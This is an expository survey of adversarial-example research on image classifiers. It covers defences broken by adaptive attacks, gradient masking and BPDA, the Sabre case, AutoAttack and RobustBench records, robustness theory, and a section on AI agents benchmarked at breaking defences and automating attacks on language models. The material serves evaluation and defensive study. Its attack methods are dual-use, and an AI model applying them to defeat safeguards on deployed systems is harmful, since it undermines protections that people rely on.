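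The attacker with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added only a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector, a digit classifier with an extra category for "adversarial", caught 98.5% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks against the classifier and its extra category together, and every attack succeeded. On average, these attacks had to change the image only 10% more than attacks on an undefended classifier.

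Nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues tested all nine. Seven relied on gradient masking. With the masking removed, six of those seven had an accuracy of 9% or less when tested on their own, and the seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The other two used forms of adversarial training. One of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the tests found nothing that contradicted the paper's claims.

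In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To check whether these better-tested defences were robust, they chose thirteen from ICLR and two other top conferences. When two defences used the same idea, they took only one.

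Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences, although almost all of the teams that proposed them had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The successful attacks used only known methods and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to every team, and all but one replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

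The samples were small, but the attackers did not pick them by outcome. Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper at one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before attacking any and reported on them all. The results apply mainly to new defence ideas, because the samples included few variants of plain adversarial training and the claims for those held up much better. Tramèr and colleagues also left open the possibility that some of the thirteen ideas might help if built and tested properly.

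### The Sabre defence

The defence that Carlini broke on stage in Vienna was Sabre, which filters a picture before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. According to Carlini, the paper's results contained two of the warning signs. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a budget of half the brightness range, where the grey-square argument limits accuracy to 10%. It also reported 94% accuracy under attack on a test where the model got only 83% without an attack.

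Carlini traced the results to the authors' test code, which applied BPDA to a part of the defence that did not need it and so gave the attack a bad gradient. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing this one line cut the robust accuracy to 0%. The authors then released a second version with a rounding step that their paper had not described. This version did need BPDA, but the test code lacked it, and adding it in one line broke the defence. The authors responded with a third version that changed about 300 lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

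The demonstration in Vienna cut accuracy from 92% to about 5% with an even smaller change. When Carlini first ran the authors' own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggested that the attack was moving the pictures in the wrong direction. Changing one character in the attack reversed the direction. The defence stayed the same, so the high score had come entirely from the faulty attack.

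Carlini needed very little work to refute each version of the defence but had to wait for the authors to provide it. They said they had a fix for the second break, and Carlini wrote to them six times in six weeks before receiving the code. A quick check is possible only when the authors hand over a complete defence and stop changing it. The reviewers could have caught the impossible numbers without any code. Why they and others missed such errors is a separate question from whether the errors were detectable.

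### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the skill or honesty of the person running it. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing any settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong labels;
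- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, uses no gradient and stops after 5,000 tries.

A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks were chosen to differ, so a defence that happens to block one will probably not block the rest. In one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, each layer of the network passed on only its largest outputs. This made the network's response change abruptly, so the gradient became a poor guide for attacks. FAB failed on every picture and left accuracy at 79%, but Square Attack cut it to 20%. All four together cut it to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% that the defence's designers had reported.

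Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of these, 49 always gave the same answer for the same picture. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and a figure 0.03 percentage points higher for the other. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the worst case, a digit classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64% to zero. Another nine models had a random component, and AutoAttack gave a lower figure for all of them, by more than 10 points for seven.

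These results are less dismal than those of the three earlier teams. Most published figures were somewhat too high, and about a quarter were badly wrong. For 36 of the 49 models, the error was 10 points or less. The figure for the model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, dropped from 47% to 44%.

AutoAttack made it much easier to compare defences, but it is still a one-sided check. Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimum for any new defence rather than the last word, and Tramèr and colleagues had argued in the same year that no fixed procedure could replace an attack tailored to the defence. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, reflects both views. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models and gave two figures for each, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically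 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the second figure can fall below the first. (What the leaderboard shows about progress over time is the subject of the next section.)

### Can AI agents do the checking?

If tailored attacks need an expert, the supply of experts limits how many defences anyone can check. Carlini alone had broken over 30 published defences by 2024. AI agents, language models that can write and run code, might remove that limit. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark to test whether they can.

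AutoAdvExBench narrowed about 612,000 papers to 211 that described distinct defences and came with code. Most of the code still failed to run after a few hours' work on each paper, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, which left 46 papers. A claim that is easy to check in principle becomes much harder to check once the code stops working. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations of defences, and the benchmark added 24 more with tidy code from Google's self-study course on testing robustness.

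For each defence, an agent could use the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 pictures. It had to return altered pictures within the budget, and it succeeded if the classifier's accuracy on them fell below half its normal level. A program could score the attempts because a successful attack is easy to confirm.

In the first version of the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed well before the attack. Of the 51 real defences, it got 31 running in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and a PGD attack on 11. When the gradient was useless for an attack, it never worked out how to fix the masking, which experts had learned to do in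 2018. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow.

Scores rose quickly. In the conference version of the benchmark later that year, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of real defences and several agents combined broke 37%. Breaking a defence on this benchmark doesn't always mean the published version is broken, because the team sometimes used simplified versions or suboptimal settings. In the first version of the benchmark, an agent's attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, compared with two days of an expert's time.

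All of these scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. The more recent evidence concerns attacks on language models, whose robustness is harder to check than that of image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved attack programs by trial and error and produced attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining ideas from them. The researchers proposed that nobody should trust a new defence's robustness figures until the defence has survived this kind of automated search.

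## How much did robustness improve?

Most of the measured progress in robustness came from adversarial training, the type of defence that held up best under re-testing. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, RobustBench lists a 2018 model with 44.04% robust accuracy and a 2024 model with 73.71%. Whether a gain of 30 points in six years is slow depends on how high the score could have gone and how many resources it took to raise it.

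### The CIFAR-10 record, year by year

The table shows the best listed result from each year. The figures are RobustBench's "best known" robust accuracy rather than the AutoAttack score.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Extra pictures and a much larger network |
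| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Extra pictures and better ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2022 | 65.79% (no new record) | 91.58% | Extra pictures and a redesigned network |
| 2023 | 70.69%, then 71.07% | 93.25%, then 93.27% | 50 million synthetic pictures, then a redesigned network |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures and more computing power |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' model. An ordinary network in the same list classifies 94.78% of unmodified pictures correctly and none under attack, so adversarial training accounts for the first 44 points. In 2019, a new loss that balances accuracy on unmodified and attacked pictures raised the score to 53.08% without extra data. Another team reached 59.53% that year by adding unlabelled pictures.

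Results from a 2020 project help separate the effect of extra pictures from that of network size. The project's best model was a WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design. It scored 65.87% with extra pictures and 57.14% without them, a difference of almost 9 points. A smaller network, with 28 layers and 10 times the basic width, scored 62.76% with extra pictures, so the larger size added about 3 points.

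Collecting more suitable photographs is laborious, so from 2021 researchers increasingly trained on images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. With 100 million of these, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%, about the same as with extra real images. In 2023, the same design reached 70.69% with 50 million images from better diffusion models. Changing the network's architecture added only another 0.38 points.

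In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic data more directly by training one design repeatedly and varying only the mix of real and generated images. Under a PGD attack, it classified 56.85% of images correctly when trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77% to 94%.

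Among RobustBench entries trained without extra images, real or synthetic, the best score rose only from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024, while the overall record rose by almost eight points. This comparison somewhat understates progress in training methods, because the strongest teams had moved on to synthetic data and had less reason to compete without it. Even so, most of the later gains depended on applying more data, larger networks and more computing power to a method from 2017.

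### Who holds the record now?

The 73.71% model was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. Several higher scores exist, but they need care.

The highest AutoAttack score in the list is 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which takes an adversarially trained model and adds a step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Its designers added this step to the 73.71% model and seemed to gain 1.6 points. A stronger attack, which used BPDA to get a usable gradient through the added step, then cut the score to 73.10%, so by the best available test the step made the model slightly less robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks models by AutoAttack score alone and still lists MeanSparse as the most robust.

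The same thing had happened in 2021, when a defence scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% under an attack transferred from the model the defence was built on. Judged by AutoAttack alone, robust accuracy would seem to have reached 71% two years before it did.

Wu and colleagues have a more credible claim to the record. In 2025 they reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for a vision transformer. RobustBench does not list the result, but the method is plain adversarial training on synthetic images, and scores from this method have usually changed little when re-tested. The same network scored 72.17% when trained for a fifth as long, so nearly 3 points came from longer training.

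The leaderboard's rules also exclude some defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation when classifying a picture, because defences that break these rules often just obstruct the attack. A more recent proposal is also hard to test. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) adds a new final stage to existing robust models and reports an improvement, but a tiny change to the input can abruptly change how this stage behaves. Ordinary gradient attacks fail on it, so Wang had to devise a new test.

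### Harder pictures and certified scores

Robust accuracy is much lower on datasets harder than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 categories, the top score listed on RobustBench is 42.67%, from 2023. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%.

On ImageNet, researchers usually allow half the CIFAR-10 budget, 4/255. The best score in Croce and colleagues' table rose from 29.22% in 2019 to 38.14% in 2020, 47.60% in 2022 and 59.68% in a paper first posted in December 2023. The gain was about as large as on CIFAR-10 and took less time.

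The table also leaves out what may be a much better result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of roughly a billion web images. If the previous record was the 59.56% at the top of the table in early 2023, the new score is about 71%. ImageNet robustness was still improving quickly in 2024 for teams that had the computing power to train at that scale.

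Certified accuracy is far lower. The only certified model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list dates from 2020. Its designers proved a robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test pictures survived the attack without being proven robust. But the model classifies only 44.73% of unmodified pictures correctly, and the best uncertified model of the same year had twice its robust accuracy. The lack of later entries is weak evidence about progress in certification, because Croce and colleagues concentrate on defences tested by attack and refer readers elsewhere for certified ones.

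### A scaling law for robustness

If more data and larger networks produced most of the recent gains, still more of both might make networks fully robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether this would work by using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers had used such formulas to plan the training of language models.

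The group trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (the values a model learns in training), on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures. They also varied picture quality by using seven generator settings, and measured it with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. FID ranged from 1.65 at the best setting to 35.54 at the worst.

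Their main formula predicts the loss L, which here combines performance on clean and attacked pictures:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their training runs, except that B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the pictures:

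B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^ε

Poor synthetic pictures therefore make each additional picture less useful and raise the lowest loss that scaling can reach. The formula gives a minimum loss of 0.56 for one of the better generators, compared with 0.48 for perfect pictures.

The formula predicted the results of training on two sets of synthetic pictures that the group had not used to fit it. It also showed that the 70.69% model from 2023 had been too large for the amount of data it trained on. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% by training a network less than a third as large on more pictures. So part of what had looked like the method's limit was inefficient use of computing power.

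Researchers then used more data and computation. The model that scored 73.71% was trained on 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The usual ten-step attack alone makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

The group's formula forecasts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with further scaling, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Reaching about that level, which is also their estimate of human performance, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than their best model used. They estimated that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need 3,000 years to do this.

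The estimate of 10³⁰ is much less certain than the formula's predictions for ordinary training runs. It extrapolates across nine powers of ten from experiments on one family of networks. The target is also very close to the plateau, where the curve is nearly flat, so moving the target or the plateau by one percentage point could change the estimate by several powers of ten. The formula also describes only one training method, and a better method would have a different curve. This is why Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that researchers need better algorithms and architectures rather than scale alone. The vision transformer's 74.97% is only a little higher than their own result, so it does not refute the forecast.

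### Why people do not score 100% either

A plateau at 90% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test pictures that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack and asked three people and GPT-4 to label the attacked versions.

On average, the people got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right. The researchers assumed that people would also get right the 7,371 pictures that the model had labelled correctly, which gives

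(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%.

On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.3%.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their labels. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the model and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. In the rest, nobody could clearly make out any object. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a perturbation limit of 8/255 sometimes allows changes to the correct answer, though it was supposed to be too small for that.

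The 90% figure is rough. All three people who labelled the pictures belonged to the research team. The pictures were made to fool a network, so the human score does not measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool people. The three also made mistakes on the unmodified versions, so some of their errors came from small, unclear pictures rather than from the attack. If the invalid pictures are the only ones that a perfect classifier must get wrong, the ceiling is about 92.7% instead.

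Removing the invalid pictures raises the best model's score to 79.5% and the estimated human score to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the ceiling does not explain it. This correction favours the model, because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among those it had got wrong.

### Is that slow?

Several calculations from the same record give quite different impressions:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
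|---|---|---|
| Raw gain, 2018 to 2024 | 73.71 − 44.04 | 29.7 points |
| Share of the gap to 100% closed | 29.67 / (100 − 44.04) | 53% |
| Share of the gap to 90% closed | 29.67 / (90 − 44.04) | 65% |
| Share of the accuracy lost to attack that the best model recovers | 73.71 / 94.78 | 78% |

The raw gain is the hardest figure to dispute, but it counts every percentage point equally and ignores the highest score achievable. Measuring the gain against a ceiling of 100% understates progress, because some of the test pictures no longer have a right answer. The 65% figure better summarizes how much of the achievable improvement researchers made, although it depends on three people's labels. It falls to 61% if the ceiling is 92.7%.

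Progress slowed after 2020, which the figures for the whole period don't show. Robust accuracy rose by 21.8 points between 2018 and 2020, closing 47% of the original gap to 90%. Over the next four years it rose by 7.8 points, closing another 17% of the original gap. By April 2026 the leaderboard had gone almost two years without a new record. These recent results don't support extrapolating from the 2024 model at a constant rate of about 5 points a year, which would have put robust accuracy at 90% by 2028.

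The last row of the table uses the formula from DARPA's GARD programme, with the leaderboard's undefended network as the starting point. By that measure, the field had passed the first-phase target of 0.3 before the programme began and reached the second-phase target of 0.7 on schedule in 2021. The third-phase target of 0.95, planned for the end of 2023, would have required a robust accuracy of 90.0%. The best model at that time had 71.07%, which gives a score of 0.75. This is only an illustration, because DARPA did not set its targets for CIFAR-10, but it suggests that DARPA was asking for roughly human performance.

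Robustness research looks worst when robust accuracy is compared with clean accuracy. The gap shows how much harder the robust task is, but it is a poor measure of speed because clean accuracy had almost no room to improve. Bunzel found that the best ordinary classifier had already reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019, and the record has since risen 0.13 points to 99.5%. The robust record gained 14 points over the same period.

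The comparison does show that robust models are less accurate on unmodified pictures, which robustness scores don't measure. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on these pictures, nearly 6 points below the best ordinary classifier. Some of that difference comes from using older network designs. The 2023 model with 70.69% robust accuracy gets 93.25% on unmodified pictures, about 2 points below Bunzel's estimate of 95.34% for an ordinary network of similar design. A company choosing between the best available products would care about the larger gap, but the smaller one is a fairer estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy.

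Progress in robustness and progress in image generation can't be measured on a common scale, although this is the comparison that makes robustness research seem slowest. Over roughly the same period, generated images went from small and blurry to convincing photographs. FID has no equivalent of the 90% ceiling, and it measures how closely generated pictures resemble real ones overall, so a few bad ones hardly matter. Robustness researchers also owed much of their progress after 2021 to better image generators, which came from work on a different problem. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained one classifier entirely on synthetic pictures and reached 71.7%, which would have been a record a year earlier.

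## Why was progress slow when errors could be caught?

Researchers can learn from a test that a defence is broken without learning how to build one that works. Robust classification may be very hard, in which case good tests would reveal one failure after another without bringing success closer. But researchers may also have wasted effort on defences that existing attacks could have ruled out before publication, or pursued a goal that was stricter than real security requires. These explanations predict different results when researchers get more data, test more carefully or change the goal.

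### Does a robust classifier exist at all?

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The best evidence that robust classifiers exist is that people still recognise most attacked pictures. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, under a certain model of how images arise, limited changes can fool any classifier. But the size of those changes depends on how sharply images vary in the model. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that human vision suggests the changes may have to be too large in real photographs for the result to matter.

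### Robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an ordinary one. The proof uses two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers, equal to y times an unknown list θ plus random noise. θ has Euclidean length √d, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4).

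A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an attacker may change every number by up to ε, the number of examples needed, n, lies in the range

c·ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′·ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants and ε is neither tiny nor above 1/4. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no algorithm can do much better than guessing, however much computing power it has.

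For example, suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The classifier multiplies each entry of a new input by the matching entry of the one labelled example and adds up the products. If both belong to the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never has the wrong sign. But the labelled example is mostly noise, and an attacker can use every noisy entry to shift the total. Changing each entry of the new input by 0.25 shifts the total by about 10,200, which is enough to cancel it. If the classifier instead uses the average of 100 examples, most of the noise disappears and the same attack shifts the total by only about 2,500.

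Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all of its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures, which it hadn't seen before. Extra training pictures later raised robust accuracy, as we would expect if a lack of data was limiting it.

The theorem depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

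Bubeck and colleagues objected that data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time can find it from relatively few examples, under a standard assumption about the data. In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed grows no faster than the dimension of the data, d.

The later record somewhat supports this objection. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so √d is about 55. But the best model on the leaderboard trained on 6,000 times as many pictures as the original training set and still failed on a quarter of the test. The comparison is only suggestive, because the constants in the theorem are unknown for real photographs and synthetic pictures may contain less new information than real ones.

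### Accuracy and robustness can conflict

More data would not help if the most accurate way to classify pictures is also a fragile one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where this is true. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak features that are each only slightly related to the label. Averaging the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker can make the average indicate the wrong class by changing every weak feature slightly, while changes that small hardly affect the strong feature.

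Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this task has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

If p is 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The limit arises because an attacked input looks just like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier with near-perfect clean accuracy must label most of those ordinary inputs correctly, so it usually gives the attacked input the other class's label, which is wrong.

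Tsipras and colleagues built the task so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. Photographs may not have this property, since people seem to classify them both accurately and robustly. The researchers replied that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile patterns that people ignore.

Between 2018 and 2024, the best CIFAR-10 models improved in both robust and clean accuracy. This suggests that the 2018 models had not reached a limit where gains in robust accuracy would lower clean accuracy. Such a trade-off may still limit how good a classifier can eventually become, but it does not explain why the 2018 models were so far below what researchers later achieved.

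### Fragile patterns that predict the right label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real pictures contain useful but fragile patterns like the weak features in that task. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with it after an attacker changes the picture within the budget. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

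Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as a dog, and pick another label at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Store it with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

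The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The visible content of its training pictures had no useful relation to the new labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the small changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered pictures.

In a harder version, all images in a class received the same wrong label. For example, all dogs were labelled as cats. A network that learned to recognise visible dogs would mislabel dogs as cats in the test. The new network still got 43.7% right.

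Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set, without attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network, the classifier had almost no robustness.

These experiments explain why ordinary classifiers did not become robust as they improved. They also help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile patterns. Of five network designs, the ones that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for another network.

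The experiments do not show that robustness is impossible. Ilyas and colleagues described a similar task on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust, but only robust training finds such a classifier.

Other researchers dispute how much the account covers. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which no network could learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful in general. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

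### Limits on computation and model size

Even with enough data and no conflict between robustness and accuracy, finding a robust classifier might take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that this can happen. They constructed a task on which a simple algorithm quickly learns an accurate classifier. A modest number of examples also contains enough information to find a robust one, but any algorithm of a certain broad type needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the input dimension d to do so.

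The proof covers "statistical query" algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. These include gradient descent but not some other methods, such as comparing a new input with its nearest known neighbour. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced this restriction with a standard assumption from cryptography. Its new task has a classifier that withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves, which makes the contrast starker.

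Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is similarly hard. If the difficulty were exponential, extra computing power should bring almost no improvement. In practice it has helped, although based on the scaling law for adversarial training, getting near human performance would take about a billion times the computation of the best model.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggested that the networks might be too small. Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

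L ≥ √(nd / p).

Keeping L small therefore takes about n × d parameters, whereas fitting the examples without regard to smoothness takes only about n.

The proof is a counting argument. In a high-dimensional space, a smooth function has nearly the same value on most inputs, so any given smooth function fits n noisy labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L². This rearranges to the formula above.

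For ImageNet's 14 million pictures, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They called this discussion "highly speculative", because the theorem concerns smoothness on the training data rather than robust accuracy on new pictures. The theorem also measures changes to a picture by their overall length instead of the largest change to any pixel value.

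The theorem also requires noisy labels, parameters of limited size, and data on which smooth functions vary little, a property called isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker limit for arbitrary data and concludes that about n parameters may sometimes be enough. Later researchers extended the original result to the losses commonly used for classification, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

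On CIFAR-10, size alone doesn't seem to be what is missing. Even if every pixel value counts as a dimension, the original training set gives 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. The scaling-law researchers trained networks with up to 316 million, and those were far from fully robust. (Adding synthetic pictures raises n and so might raise the requirement.)

### Why difficulty is only part of the answer

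The difficulty of the problem explains why robust accuracy was low, but not why so many papers reported that it was high. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini agreed that defences are "really hard" but added that this "can't be all". He compared the field with encryption. AES, a standard method for encrypting data, was "basically perfect" after six years, while robustness researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

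The comparison with cipher design is a little unfair, because the designer of a cipher can choose any function that is secure and practical, while a classifier has to match human judgements about pictures. But it's a good reason to look at how researchers worked as well as what they worked on.

### Publication incentives

Carlini blamed three things in his 2020 essay about the thirteen defences he and his colleagues broke. First, testing a defence properly is difficult, particularly for people without a security background. Second, qualified reviewers were scarce. Leading machine learning conferences were each receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so some papers would reach only reviewers who couldn't spot a bad test. Third, researchers who had spent six months on a defence had little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that no conference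 wanted.

He did not accuse anyone of cheating. Strong attacks take time to develop, and people with limited time tend to skip work that nobody requires and that can only hurt their paper. Some of the papers whose defenses were broken even included long arguments that gradient masking did not explain their results, although it did.

Carlini also thought reviewers rewarded the wrong claims. As far as he could tell, a defence had to claim high accuracy against every kind of attacker to get into a top conference. Papers that claimed less, such as protection against one realistic, limited attacker, "never get accepted". Nobody knew how to stop every attacker, so this favoured papers whose claims were wrong.

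*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) goes further and attributes the field's lack of progress largely to such practices. It argues that researchers chased better benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. Other teams later broke more than 50 defences from top conferences, often with standard attacks that were already available when the defences were published. A broken defence takes time to develop and then gives later researchers little to build on.

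*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers became too suspicious of defences, rather than too lenient, because so many had been broken. In one case from 2020, reviewers rejected a paper's defence as a clever form of gradient masking but didn't name an attack that would break it. The paper also counts 21 papers on adversarial attacks and only 4 on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. That count is weak evidence of unfairness, because it doesn't show how many defence papers the conferences received or how many of those defences worked.

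Both complaints can be true, because reviewers who cannot tell a working defence from a broken one will accept some bad papers and reject some good ones. Carlini also agrees with Eykholt and colleagues that reviewers expected too much and so discouraged modest but useful defences.

The CIFAR-10 record rose more slowly after AutoAttack improved testing in 2020 than it had before. If bad testing had been the main obstacle, progress should have sped up. This is the strongest objection to blaming the field's practices, but it isn't decisive, because the easiest gains may have come first and better tests may take years to lead to better ideas. Still, adversarial training had survived careful testing since 2018, and false claims about other defences can't explain its slow improvement after 2020.

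### Was the goal badly chosen?

Critics of the usual threat model think researchers were solving the wrong problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, but found no compelling case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind.

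An attacker may not need to alter an input at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the small-change rule to define a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to more realistic problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the solutions did not carry over, because the best defences worked by training directly against the kind of attack being measured.

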